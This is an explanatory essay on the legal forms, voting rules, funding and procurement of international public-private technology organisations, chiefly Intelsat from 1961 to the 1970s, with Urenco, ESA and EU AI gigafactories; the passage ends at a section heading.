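# How international public-private technology organisations are designed and governed

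## What these organisations are and the choices their founders make

An international public-private technology organisation is a body that several states set up together to build and run a technology, with private firms taking part as owners, managers, contractors or customers. In 1964 the United States and a group of allies founded Intelsat, which ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together through shared companies, and Urenco grew out of that agreement. European governments have tried similar joint projects for rockets, airliners and satellite navigation. Since January 2026 the European Union has also had a legal basis for supporting "gigafactories", very large computing centres for artificial intelligence (AI).

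All these bodies make something, or pay to have it made, and then sell or share it. An inspectorate such as the International Atomic Energy Agency only checks what others do with nuclear material, and the members of a standards body agree on technical rules that they then apply themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts regulation, standard-setting, non-proliferation and public-private partnership as separate systems, and notes that they already exist together in the pharmaceutical, defence and chemical industries. A builder can also have some say over its rivals. Intelsat's permanent treaty, which the United Nations Treaty Series printed as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), required members to consult the organisation before setting up international satellites of their own.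 But a builder has to settle matters that an inspectorate does not, such as whose factories get the orders and who may take the product home.

Most public-private partnerships involve a single government. *Public-Private Partnerships in Outer Space* (Teeratanabodee, 2025) follows the OECD in defining such a partnership as a long-term agreement under which a private partner funds and delivers a public service and shares the risk. When several governments take part, they must first agree on terms with one another, and this is much of the difficulty.

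### Legal forms

States have mainly used four legal forms. One is the treaty organisation, which states create by agreement. It has its own legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. Intelsat began as a looser joint venture under a provisional agreement in 1964 and became a treaty organisation in 1973, when its permanent treaty came into force.

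A jointly owned company under a committee of governments is a lighter arrangement. The Urenco governments chose it in the Treaty of Almelo, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971). The companies do business on commercial terms, but they must carry out the directives of a Joint Committee with one representative from each government.

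A joint undertaking is a body, found only in EU law, through which the EU, its member states and often industry fund and run a technology programme. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* widened the remit of one of them, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), to cover AI gigafactories.

A concession is a contract under which private firms finance, build and run public infrastructure and earn their money back through charges to users, sometimes supplemented by public payments. It need not create a new public body. The arrangement is a concession only if the firms carry real risk. If the state promises to cover their losses, they are ordinary contractors working on a long-term project. The EU first hoped to build Galileo, its satellite navigation system, under a concession.

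Founders can combine these forms. COMSAT, a private American company, managed Intelsat's system from the start and stayed on under contract for some years after Intelsat became a treaty organisation.

### Six choices

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states design international institutions deliberately, to further their own goals, and quarrel over the design because it affects who gains. They compare institutions on membership, scope, centralisation of tasks, control and flexibility. Their list covers everything from the United Nations to a fisheries deal, so it has no separate headings for money or property. A body that owns satellites or centrifuges needs both headings, while its technology settles much of its scope. That leaves its founders six choices: who may join, how members share the votes, who pays and in what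 form, who manages and builds, who owns and may use the results, and how members can revise or end the deal.

A wide membership brings in customers and capital. It also leaves fewer outsiders who might evade or undermine the rules, which Koremenos and colleagues mention as a practical reason to be inclusive. But it slows bargaining, because more governments must agree on how to divide expenses and gains. Intelsat's lasting treaty was open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, whereas the Treaty of Almelo had three parties, who could admit outside collaborators only by joint agreement. Founders must also decide which firms can take part. The coordinator of an AI gigafactory must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by owners established there. While the regulation was still in draft, the Council of the European Union (2025) strengthened the safeguards on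 companies from non-participating states, citing threats to the Union's security and strategic assets.

Votes can be equal or weighted by each member's investment, use of the system or payments. Founders usually also require a supermajority, a set share of the votes above one half, to pass a decision. Combined with weighted voting, this protects small members but can give a large one a veto. If one member holds 40 of 100 votes and a decision needs two-thirds, that member needs about 27 more votes to pass a motion, but it can block any motion because the others hold only 60. Founders who want to protect small members without creating a veto can add a second way to pass a motion. At Intelsat after 1973, for example, a motion also passed if all but three of the governors on its board supported it, regardless of their voting weight.

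Weighted voting also requires a way to calculate the weights. Intelsat's Operating Agreement, as reproduced by the Macao Printing Bureau, measured use by dividing a member's satellite charges over six months by the number of days for which it owed charges. Shares changed every March. Such a formula addresses a problem that Koremenos and colleagues see in the United Nations, where Germany and Japan have never been able to reverse the 1944–45 decision that denied them permanent seats on the Security Council. Votes based on use adjust automatically, but a founder that starts out dominant loses influence as other members' traffic grows. Unanimity requires no weights. The Joint Committee at Almelo takes every decision unanimously, which is workable for three governments but would be difficult for a large membership.

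Members may pay in cash, in proportion to their share, or in kind, by providing parts, services or computing time. In-kind contributions appeal to ministers because they keep work and skills at home, but someone must then price each part and make the parts fit together. Members must also agree on what counts as a contribution. States in EuroHPC, for instance, may lend it time on their machines, but under the 2026 regulation that time is neither a financial nor an in-kind contribution. Public money can also come with conditions. For example, other members of the undertaking must at least match any extra EU funds for gigafactories.

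A government can support a privately funded project without owning any of it by acting as an anchor customer, a public buyer whose advance commitment makes the private investment worthwhile. According to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), the EU may now own a share of the gigafactories' computing time and pass it on to start-ups. If the EU commits to that share before the builders have raised their money, it comes close to being an anchor customer.

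The work itself may go to the organisation's own staff, to a contracted manager or to a company that the members own. Whoever manages must then choose suppliers, and here founders face a plain conflict between value for money and jobs at home. Intelsat's treaty of 1971 prescribed open international tenders, with contracts going to the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. The European Space Agency (ESA) has instead followed fair return, the rule that a country's firms should receive contracts in proportion to what the country pays. The ESA Convention, which JAXA, Japan's space agency, has put online, turns the rule into a number, the return coefficient:

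return coefficient = (country's share of the value of all contracts) ÷ (country's share of all contributions)

ESA's fair return policy compares each country's share of contracts with its share of the budget, so a country that pays 10 per cent of the budget and whose firms win 9 per cent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.9. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* quotes the Convention's aims, under which competitive bidding applies except where it conflicts with the others. Fair return gives parliaments a reason to keep paying, but it also complicates procurement. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a position paper from the European space industry, describes a delicate balance between protecting members' investments and leaner procurement. In December 2024, Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* reported that ESA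 would let winning bidders choose how to spend a contract's value, starting with launches.

Founders decide separately who owns the technology and who may use it. Under the 1971 treaty, Intelsat owned the satellites, its investors held a financial interest in the whole, and every user paid the same rate for the same service. The Almelo governments restricted the use of their technology much more tightly. None of them may exploit the centrifuge process commercially outside the partnership, and the Joint Committee must agree before information, licences or equipment leave their territories.

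The last choice is how the organisation will handle change. Koremenos and colleagues distinguish escape clauses, which let a member cope with a shock without changing the rules, from clauses that force members to renegotiate the rules. Intelsat's founders used the second, stronger kind when they signed interim agreements in 1964 with a promise to negotiate definitive ones later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes that promise as a concession the United States made to get a fast deal on favourable terms.

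Members could leave the definitive treaty fairly easily, with three months' notice, but amending it was hard. An amendment needed a two-thirds vote in the assembly of member states and then ratification, either by two-thirds of the members holding two-thirds of the investment or by 85 per cent of the members regardless of investment. Once ratified, it bound all remaining members, including those that had not ratified it. The assembly's two-thirds rule outlasted the commercial system and still applied in ITSO, the treaty body that remains of Intelsat. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) records that member states used the rule in 2007 to approve an amendment protecting their shared orbital positions. Under the Treaty of Almelo, no member could give notice for the first ten years, and the notice period after that was one year. The duties of secrecy continue after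 a member leaves until the governments agree on replacements.

### Parties and Signatories

Several of these bodies keep political decisions apart from business ones, Intelsat most formally. A state that joined the Intelsat treaty was a Party. Each Party then signed a second agreement, the operating agreement, or named a telecommunications company or ministry to sign it. Whoever signed was the Signatory, which invested, voted on business matters and received returns. The Parties met in an assembly, with one vote each, to deal with matters that concerned them "as sovereign States", in the words of the treaty in the United Nations Treaty Series. A board with weighted votes approved the budgets and bought the satellites. Neither the assembly nor the board could interfere with the other's powers.

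One reason for such a split is competence, since a foreign ministry has no particular expertise in choosing satellites and a telephone company should not be deciding relations with outside states. But I suspect the voting matters more.

A small state will not join an organisation in which it has no influence, and a large investor will not let an assembly control its money if it has only one vote among dozens. Having two chambers can satisfy both, because one can give every member an equal vote while the other weights votes by financial contribution.

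The separation between government and company is never complete. COMSAT was a private corporation and the American Signatory, but three US agencies shared the task of instructing it, according to *Telecommunications* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The governments at Almelo divided responsibilities differently. A British minister told Parliament in December 1969 that the joint companies would own, design and build the plants, while an intergovernmental committee supervised safeguards, security and agreements with other countries (Hansard, 1969). In the final treaty, that committee also approves the sites of major installations. Most companies would choose their own sites, but location is a political question when the process can produce bomb material. Teeratanabodee's general reason for such oversight is that firms seek profit and may put it ahead of their public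 partners' security concerns.

### Four tests of success

Whether such an organisation succeeded depends on the test used, and four tests apply to every case: whether it produced a technology that worked, whether it did so within the time and cost its founders had planned, whether its members achieved their political aims, and whether dangerous knowledge stayed under control. Survival is not one of these tests. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to eventually abandon an institution from which they no longer gain, so a long life suggests that members benefit in some way, but the benefit may be jobs or prestige.

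A body can pass one of these tests and fail another because a rule that serves one aim often harms a second. Fair return keeps governments loyal but can slow procurement. Secrecy protects a centrifuge design but leaves fewer people who might improve it. Intelsat had to offer service everywhere at non-discriminatory prices, which suited its political purpose. But GAO found that by 1996 many of its Signatories believed this duty hindered them in a changing market.

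The political test is the hardest to apply, since members want different things. Forethought concludes that early Intelsat broadly achieved its objectives, citing global coverage within five years and the small size of the rival Soviet system. Those objectives were largely American, and the European allies, who wanted access to the technology and a say in running it, might have judged the results differently. Forethought also counts the spread of American influence in Intelsat's favour, but that had many causes besides satellites. Control of dangerous knowledge is central to uranium enrichment and barely an issue for airliners. It also matters for satellites, because the rockets that launch them have much in common with missiles.

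### The cases

Besides Intelsat, Urenco, Galileo and the gigafactories, the cases are Inmarsat, which provided satellite links to ships; the Europa rocket; Airbus; CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; and ITER, an international fusion reactor project. They cover all four legal forms and outcomes from commercial success to abandonment. Some also matter because people now cite them as models for AI. Forethought observes that writers on an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work, have usually looked to CERN or to the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. It offers Intelsat as a further model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) refers to various proposals for such a project. The cases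 are not a random sample. Joint ventures that collapsed in negotiation leave little trace, so the success rate among the famous ones is a poor guide to a new venture's chances.

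## Intelsat from 1961 to 1973: a global satellite system under American control

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides what the United States could do to win the space race. As Forethought recounts, Vice President Lyndon Johnson suggested a moon landing and a worldwide system of communications satellites, and Kennedy proposed both to Congress in May. NASA ran the moon programme as a national effort. The government brought other countries into the satellite project, although it could have paid for and launched the satellites by itself.

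### Why the United States shared the system

America's allies had put little pressure on Washington to share. They had no rockets that could carry a communications satellite, and American firms led the world in building the satellites. According to Pelton's *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, the Soviet Union was stronger in rockets but weaker in satellite design. William Gilbert Carter, who handled the subject at the State Department, recalled in Seavey's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985) that Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, had been a terrible blow in 1957. The Americans had now overtaken the Soviet Union in communications satellites, and officials wanted to use that lead to win credit abroad, which a system open to every country would do better than an American monopoly.

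The government particularly wanted credit in developing countries. It hoped to keep them from turning communist, to spread American culture and to draw their trade away from the former colonial powers. Telephone routes still followed the old empires, and Carter noted that calls between north and south passed through London or Paris. Richard Colino, a regulator who later worked for COMSAT, said that even in the late 1960s some calls between Chile and Argentina went through New York (Seavey, 1985, *Interview with Richard Colino*). A satellite could link such countries directly.

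AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and carried almost all American calls abroad. In the summer of 1960 it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, that it planned a global satellite system of its own. The design needed about 15 satellites at medium altitude, working in turn. Because satellites at that height move across the sky as seen from the ground, each ground station would need two large dishes, one to follow the satellite in use and one to pick up the next, and preferably a third as a spare. Only busy routes, such as those across the North Atlantic, could earn enough to pay for such stations.

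A geostationary satellite avoids this expense. It circles above the equator at a height of 22,300 miles (about 35,800 km), where one orbit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth. It therefore appears to stay still in the sky, so a ground station needs only a single, almost fixed dish. In the early 1960s this was the less proven design. Forethought accepts that AT&T's plan would probably have produced an international network sooner, but not one that reached developing countries. The armed forces also preferred geostationary satellites, because the ground stations could be simple and perhaps portable.

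An American-owned system with foreign customers might still have met these aims, and Carter remembered colleagues who wanted simply to build it and let others use it. The United States could build the satellites alone, but it needed foreign cooperation to run them as a business. Every international call has a foreign end, so a foreign telephone authority had to build or permit a ground station and route its calls through it. Many of these authorities had their own cables and radio links to protect. Carter believed that the system could not have covered its costs without European traffic. The United States also needed radio frequencies, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) allocates by a vote in which every country counts equally.

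### The 1962 Act and COMSAT

Officials first had to settle who would own the American part. The Defense Department favoured a private owner as the quickest solution. The State Department thought a public body would look better abroad, and the Justice Department worried about monopoly. Colino recalled that his employer, the FCC, wanted the telephone companies to own the system jointly. In the Senate, opponents of the bill delayed it for weeks with a filibuster.

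In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (1962), the US Congress combined private ownership with public obligations. The Act authorised a new Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, which would earn profits for its shareholders and would not be a government agency. COMSAT had to give all authorised users equal access and buy its equipment competitively. Congress also told the government to direct "care and attention" towards service for poorer countries as well as rich ones.

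Telephone and telegraph companies, known in American law as carriers, elected six of COMSAT's fifteen directors. The other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. Carriers could own no more than half of the voting shares, and no single carrier could vote for more than three directors. The three-director limit mattered most to AT&T, which had three executives on the first elected board.

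In June 1964 COMSAT sold ten million shares at $20 each. According to COMSAT's tenth-anniversary chronology, demand exceeded supply on the first day and the sale raised about $196 million after costs. More than 130,000 members of the public bought half of the shares and 163 carriers bought the rest. About a hundred of the carriers later sold all their shares. By the end of 1972 carriers held about 30 per cent of COMSAT, and AT&T owned nearly all of that.

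The government kept some control over the company by other means. The President supervised its dealings with foreign governments, and the FCC regulated its charges, borrowing and purchasing. If the Secretary of State advised that the national interest required a satellite link to a particular place abroad, the FCC had to begin proceedings to order one. Carter thought perhaps the biggest conflict in the Act was that a company that had to make money was also supposed to demonstrate the peaceful use of space to all mankind.

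### Two years of negotiation

Congress had called for international cooperation without deciding what form it should take. Carter told Seavey that his department did not even have a discussion paper when Britain and Canada asked for talks a few weeks after the Act passed. Carter wrote one, and the three governments met at the end of October 1962. His paper already contained much of the later deal. Under it, other countries could own part of the satellites and share in decisions, and the joint system would not include ground stations.

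Philip Graham, who chaired COMSAT's founding directors, preferred to make a separate agreement with each country, as telephone companies had always done for cables. Carter toured Western Europe in November and presented the State Department's plan first. By his own account, the visit helped convince the Europeans that the Americans could outmanoeuvre each of them if they bargained separately. They decided to negotiate as a group.

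The agreements were ready less than two years later, partly because so few countries took part. The Americans kept the matter out of the United Nations, where they expected long debates, Soviet delay and pressure for equal votes. They began with Western Europe and Canada, whose calls would keep the system in business, and then added Australia and Japan. The final conference, in July 1964, lasted four days, and Doyle's *International Satellite Communications and the Law* lists seventeen countries there.

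The European group also saved time, because it had a single spokesman, the Italian diplomat Egidio Ortona, and had to settle many of its quarrels before meeting the Americans. The arrangement helped the Europeans too, since each had little to bargain with alone, but together they controlled the European end of most of the calls that the first satellites would carry. Forethought reports that they considered threatening to build a rival system but dropped the idea because their technology was too far behind.

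The negotiators postponed the hardest question, which was how long the Americans would stay in charge. European industry expected to catch up, and Carter recalled a fear that American technology would dominate forever. Because the agreements were interim, the Europeans could accept terms they disliked and bargain again later from a stronger position. American officials wanted a quick signature, and COMSAT hoped that good work in the meantime would make it hard to replace.

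Carter also gave much of the credit to the decision to write two texts, a political one for the foreign ministries and a commercial "special agreement" for the telephone administrations. The American delegation divided its work the same way, with a diplomat speaking on political points and COMSAT's vice-president, John Johnson, on commercial ones.

COMSAT was sometimes an unwilling partner. Its chairman by then, Leo Welch, once refused to send anyone to a drafting session in London unless Johnson led the delegation. The company was preparing its share sale at the time, and the State Department had the right to comment on the registration papers. Carter and two colleagues drafted a comment saying that COMSAT's refusal left no prospect of an international agreement. They read it to Welch over the telephone, and he gave way. Colino, who was not in the room, heard that the board was close to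 rejecting the finished agreements in June 1964 until Welch threatened to resign. Carter and Colino were both recalling events from twenty years earlier, but they agree that COMSAT had wanted ordinary commercial contracts and that the government insisted on a treaty.

The Europeans wanted a regular meeting at which every country had an equal voice, but Welch successfully opposed it. Carter later came to think that such a meeting would have let members air their grievances and eased some of the pressure on the renegotiation.

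### The terms of 1964

The two agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, and nineteen states had signed by January 1965. Both texts appear in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). An Interim Communications Satellite Committee set policy for the organisation, which had no staff of its own, and COMSAT carried out that policy as manager.

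Each Signatory, the company or ministry that invested on its country's behalf, had a quota that determined its votes and its share of the costs and ownership of the satellites. A Signatory with at least 1.5 per cent had its own seat on the committee, and smaller ones could combine quotas to get one. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. Forethought points out that they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 km, which raised the American figure by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

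The members planned for a total cost of $200 million. The American quota of 61 per cent came to $122 million, the British quota of 8.4 per cent to $16.8 million, and the Vatican's quota of 0.05 per cent to $100,000. No member had to pay more than its share of the estimate. If costs rose and a member declined to contribute more, others could take over its part, and the quotas changed accordingly. If contributions looked likely to pass $300 million, the Signatories had to hold a special conference first. Charges for satellite time had to cover running costs, repay the capital and give the investors a return. States that did not join could still lease channels, as Slotten (2015) notes in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*.

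COMSAT and the committee were to award contracts for the best equipment at the best price. They had to spread the work among member countries, roughly in proportion to their quotas, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. This fair-return rule would seldom help European firms that had never built a communications satellite, because their bids were unlikely to be comparable. COMSAT evaluated the bids, recommended a winner and signed the contract in its own name, but the committee had to approve every contract above $500,000.

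Members did gain access to the satellite technology. Contractors normally had to disclose the inventions and technical data that arose from their work. Any Signatory, or any firm in its country, could use them without paying royalties, but only in equipment for the shared system, so a European firm could not rely on this rule to build a rival satellite. The rule excluded rockets altogether.

The parties set dates for the promised renegotiation. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements within a year of the global system starting work, and no later than 1 January 1969. The United States would then call a conference within three months, and the parties would aim to have a new treaty in force by the start of 1970. They also agreed in advance that the treaty would open membership to every ITU country, protect existing investments and give all parties a chance to influence general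 policy. However, there was no penalty for delay, and the interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. A slow renegotiation therefore suited the Americans, whose position was strongest under the interim terms. Those terms lasted until February 1973.

### Who could pass a decision and who could block one

The committee tried to act unanimously. When it could not, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters. COMSAT had 61 of the 100 votes, so it could pass an ordinary motion by itself. Britain had 8.4 votes, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2 each. Ten smaller European members had 5.7 between them.

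Fourteen kinds of decision required wider support, among them the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's own fee. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5:

votes needed = 61 + 12.5 = 73.5

The other members had only 39 votes, so nothing could pass without COMSAT. But COMSAT also needed votes from other members. With the combined 8.5 votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, it would have had only 69.5 and still needed at least 4 more from Europe. Britain, France or West Germany alone could have supplied them.

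To block one of these decisions, members had to withhold more than 26.5 of the 39 non-American votes. The Europeans had 30.5, so they could block a decision together, but not if Britain, France or West Germany sided with COMSAT and the non-Europeans. Those three countries had only 20.6 votes between them, so they could not block a decision by themselves. Acting as a bloc therefore mattered as much in the committee as it had in the negotiations.

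For some of the fourteen matters, including budgets, contracts and launches for the first stages of the programme and the choice of satellite for the global system, fewer votes were required if the committee had still not agreed after 60 days. COMSAT then needed only 8.5 votes besides its own, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. It could overrule a united Europe only if all three sided with it. Britain's 8.4 votes were just too few to give COMSAT the votes it needed without another member. The match between the threshold and the three countries' combined votes is unlikely to be a coincidence. According to Forethought, the United States had insisted on including them as a counterweight to the European bloc. A quorum also required members with at least 8.5 votes besides COMSAT's, so the Europeans could not stop business by staying away.

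Decisions on charges, extra contributions, COMSAT's fee and the terms for new members still needed 12.5 votes beyond COMSAT's own, so a united Europe could block them indefinitely.

When new members joined, each received a quota, and the existing members' quotas shrank in proportion. The newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 per cent in total, so the founders kept at least 83 per cent of their starting shares. COMSAT started with 61 per cent, so its share could not fall below 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83), which was still a majority. Forethought gives the American starting share as 60.1 per cent, but the annex to the treaty lists 61.0. A starting share of 60.1 per cent would not have guaranteed a majority, because the minimum would have been 49.9 per cent.

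| | Founding quotas | After the maximum dilution |
|---|---|---|
| United States (COMSAT) | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Votes needed for a listed decision | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Votes needed after 60 days, where the lower bar applied | 69.5 | 59.1 |
| Votes that could block a listed decision | more than 26.5 | more than 36.9 |
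| Votes that could block after 60 days | more than 30.5 | more than 40.9 |

Dilution threatened the Europeans more than the Americans. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, COMSAT could in principle get the 12.5 votes it needed from them and the three non-European founders, without any European votes. If the newcomers reached their maximum share, they could supply all 12.5 votes themselves. The founders other than COMSAT would then have had 32.4 votes in total, too few to block anything that COMSAT and the newcomers both wanted. Canada, Australia and Japan also lost their special position, because their combined 7.1 votes no longer reached 8.5. These are extreme cases, since newcomers would not always have voted as a group or with COMSAT.

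Forethought notes that in practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The Europeans had their own reasons to accept weighted voting. Slotten observes that it gave them more influence than most other countries had, and that Britain looked to the International Monetary Fund as a model.

### The choice of orbit and Early Bird

The 1964 agreement provided for one or more geostationary satellites in 1965, as an experimental and operational first phase, and left the design of later satellites to the committee. AT&T and many European telephone administrations still preferred medium altitude. Their main technical objection was that a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back, which AT&T said would spoil conversation. Carter suspected that the Europeans also wanted to keep other countries' calls passing through London and Paris,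 as a system for busy routes only would do.

In July 1963, NASA launched Syncom 2, a working experimental satellite of the geostationary type. American officials demonstrated it that autumn at an ITU conference in Geneva on allocating frequencies for space. They ran a telephone line from the conference to a navy ship in Spain whose dish could reach the satellite, and another from a NASA centre in the United States to the UN in New York. For a week, delegates could call their UN ambassadors via the satellite and judge the sound quality.

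This probably did not fully settle the matter, although Carter believed it did. When COMSAT sold its shares the following June, it still based the amount on the cost of a medium-altitude system, and the treaty in August left the question open. Colino recalled that studies by ITT, TRW, Lockheed and others had all advised against geostationary satellites, and that the FCC let COMSAT try one because it seemed an experiment worth doing. The demonstration showed that people could hold a conversation over such a link, but nobody had yet run a commercial service on one.

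COMSAT ordered that satellite, later named Early Bird, from Hughes Aircraft in April 1964. Intelsat did not exist yet, but its members later shared the cost. Early Bird was launched on 6 April 1965 and began commercial service on 28 June. It could carry 240 telephone circuits or one television channel, and by COMSAT's figures it increased transatlantic telephone capacity by nearly two-thirds. It was still a cable in the sky, as Pelton puts it, linking only two points at a time, and it could not carry telephone calls during a television broadcast.

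Public bodies helped create the early demand. American officials pressed AT&T to promise traffic for Early Bird. NASA then needed links to its ships for the moon programme and offered to pay for a slightly improved satellite, Intelsat II, which COMSAT ordered in November 1965. NASA was in effect an anchor customer, and Colino described its business as an unplanned windfall that paid for half the satellite system.

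The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that the new model mainly served NASA and would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. Johnson, who chaired the committee for COMSAT, persuaded the members. Pelton, who worked for him, remembers that at least three other members had to agree to any decision, whatever their size. The treaty had no such rule. Decisions depended on the number of votes, and Switzerland's two had little effect unless nearly all of Europe voted with it.

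Intelsat became a global system with its Intelsat III satellites. COMSAT ordered six of them from the American firm TRW in June 1966. The first was lost in a launch failure, but others followed, and Intelsat covered every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. In the 1964 agreement, the members had aimed for basic global coverage in the latter part of 1967, so they were about two years late. The delay seems modest for a new technology, though Forethought's favourable assessment does not mention it.

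Pelton says that Intelsat first charged $64,000 a year for a voice circuit and halved the price after the first successful Intelsat III satellite. By late 1972, 49 countries had ground stations in the network. Carter recalled that developing countries had started to join once Early Bird showed that a nearly fixed dish was enough.

### Complaints about COMSAT and American contractors

The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, although the agreement was open to it as an ITU member. The Soviet jurist I. Cheprov called the arrangement a disguise for American big business. Doyle, an American lawyer, found no evidence of trickery but did not dispute that COMSAT had the dominant voice.

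The allies complained more specifically that COMSAT was both the largest investor and the manager that the investors were supposed to supervise. The rules of procedure also reserved the chair for COMSAT. Colino told Seavey that COMSAT wrote the papers on management questions and often used them to announce what it had already done. The distribution of votes does not reflect this power. A member could help to block a contract, but without its own engineers in the organisation it could hardly judge whether a different contract would have been better. The special agreement let members nominate technicians to help assess designs, but COMSAT had to approve the committee's choices.

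In 1968 the consultants Booz-Allen studied the committee after many of its members had asked for a review. They found that members felt bullied and ignored, and they warned of a potentially explosive situation. Colino called the finding completely accurate. He said COMSAT had given its own laboratories unnecessary work at the partners' expense. He also said it had influenced the design of the next satellite, Intelsat IV, so that it could reuse the design for an American domestic system, and had denied this when the partners asked. When he said this, Colino was head of Intelsat and in dispute with Washington over competing satellites, so he had some reason to be hard on his old employer. But he had also been one of COMSAT's chief negotiators, so the admission reflected poorly on him too.

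The complaint about American contractors is less clear-cut. Hughes and TRW built the satellites, while European firms mostly made ground stations and parts. European governments had hoped that membership would build up their own space industries, but they had signed the rule on price and quality, which was likely to favour American firms while only those firms had experience of such satellites. The rule probably gave the Europeans better service sooner, but it gave them little industrial work for their money. Pelton traces the later European launcher Ariane partly to the wish to sell launches to Intelsat.

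Some American officials expected COMSAT's hard line to backfire. Colino recalled their view during the 1964 talks that the company should be allowed to keep all of the management if it insisted, because in five years it would lose more than it needed to. When the conference on a permanent treaty opened in February 1969, the other members were determined to have an organisation with its own legal personality and staff.

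## Intelsat after 1973 and Inmarsat: shared control, competition and privatisation

The conference that opened in February 1969 took two and a half years to produce a treaty. Delay suited the Americans, but they could not settle the matter alone. According to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series, the treaty would take effect only after two-thirds of the existing member states had joined, and those states had to account for at least two-thirds of the investment. COMSAT held more than half of the investment, so the treaty could not take effect without the United States, but it also needed the support of dozens of other governments, many of which wanted COMSAT's control to end.

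The treaty opened for signature in August 1971 and came into force on 12 February 1973. The United States gave up its guaranteed majority, and COMSAT gave up its permanent role as manager. Members also gained a procedure for launching their own satellites. In return, Intelsat's headquarters would be in Washington, and votes would still depend on use of the system, which favoured the United States as the largest user.

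COMSAT handed over the management of Intelsat in stages. For six years it continued to run the satellites under a contract that covered its costs and paid a fixed annual fee. A Secretary General employed by Intelsat did the remaining work, but had no authority over COMSAT and could only observe its negotiations of large contracts. A Director General with full authority had to take office by the end of 1976, and COMSAT's contract ended in February 1979.

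The negotiators had not agreed on what should replace the contract, so they gave the board four years to study the question and the member states one more year to decide. The board was to take advice from at least three management consultancies in different parts of the world. The negotiators also told the future Director General to contract out technical work as far as practicable, so COMSAT could hope to keep some of it. In 1964 the members had postponed a hard question without any penalty for delay, whereas this time they postponed the details but fixed the date on which COMSAT's mandate would end.

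### How members shared control

In 1964, COMSAT rejected a regular meeting at which every country had an equal voice. The permanent treaty created two such meetings, one for states and one for investors, alongside a board with weighted votes.

| Body | Who sat in it | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | All member states | One each; two-thirds for matters of substance | Long-term policy, treaty amendments, opinions on separate satellite systems |
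| Meeting of Signatories | All investors | One each; two-thirds for matters of substance | General rules on charges, capacity and ground stations; the limit on total capital |
| Board of Governors | About 20 larger investors or groups of investors, plus up to five regional groups | Weighted by use, with a cap of 40 per cent | Satellites, contracts, budgets and prices |
| Director General | Head of Intelsat's staff | None | Daily management |

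A Signatory needed a minimum investment share to have its own governor, and the Meeting of Signatories reset that minimum every year to keep the board at about twenty governors. Smaller investors could combine their shares to reach the minimum. Five or more Signatories from the same region could also claim a seat together, however little they had invested.

No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Any excess was split equally among the other governors, which helped the smallest most. If the largest investor's governor had 46 of 100 votes on a board of 21, the other 20 governors would each gain 0.3 votes. This would increase the voting weight of a governor with one vote by 30 per cent, but that of a governor with ten votes by only 3 per cent.

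A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their voting shares. An investor with 40 per cent of the votes could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three other governors to vote with it to be sure of blocking a decision. Under the interim rules, COMSAT could block a decision alone.

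The cap eventually became irrelevant as COMSAT's share fell. By 1996 the share was 19 per cent, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996). COMSAT was still the largest investor and user, but it no longer had the third of the votes needed to block a weighted decision by itself.

Each year, Signatories whose share of Intelsat's traffic had grown bought part of the system from those whose share had shrunk. The price was based on the original cost of Intelsat's assets, less depreciation and debts. If the assets were worth $1 billion on this basis, a Signatory that went from 5 to 6 per cent paid $10 million. Signatories could decline some of an increase if others were willing to take it, but each had to hold at least 0.05 per cent. Using the system for ordinary domestic calls increased a Signatory's investment but not its votes.

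This arrangement took most of the heat out of disputes about the general level of prices. Suppose that the members are the only users. A member with 10 per cent of the use pays 10 per cent of all charges, and later receives 10 per cent of whatever remains after costs:

net payment = share × charges − share × (charges − costs) = share × costs

The member therefore bears 10 per cent of the costs whether prices are high or low. If its own traffic causes much less than 10 per cent of the costs, for instance because most of its calls run over a few busy links that are cheap to serve, it subsidises the other members. The treaty required the same price everywhere for the same service, so countries with busy routes subsidised countries with quiet ones. The subsidy lasted only as long as there was no cheaper way to carry the busy traffic.

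### Satellites outside the system

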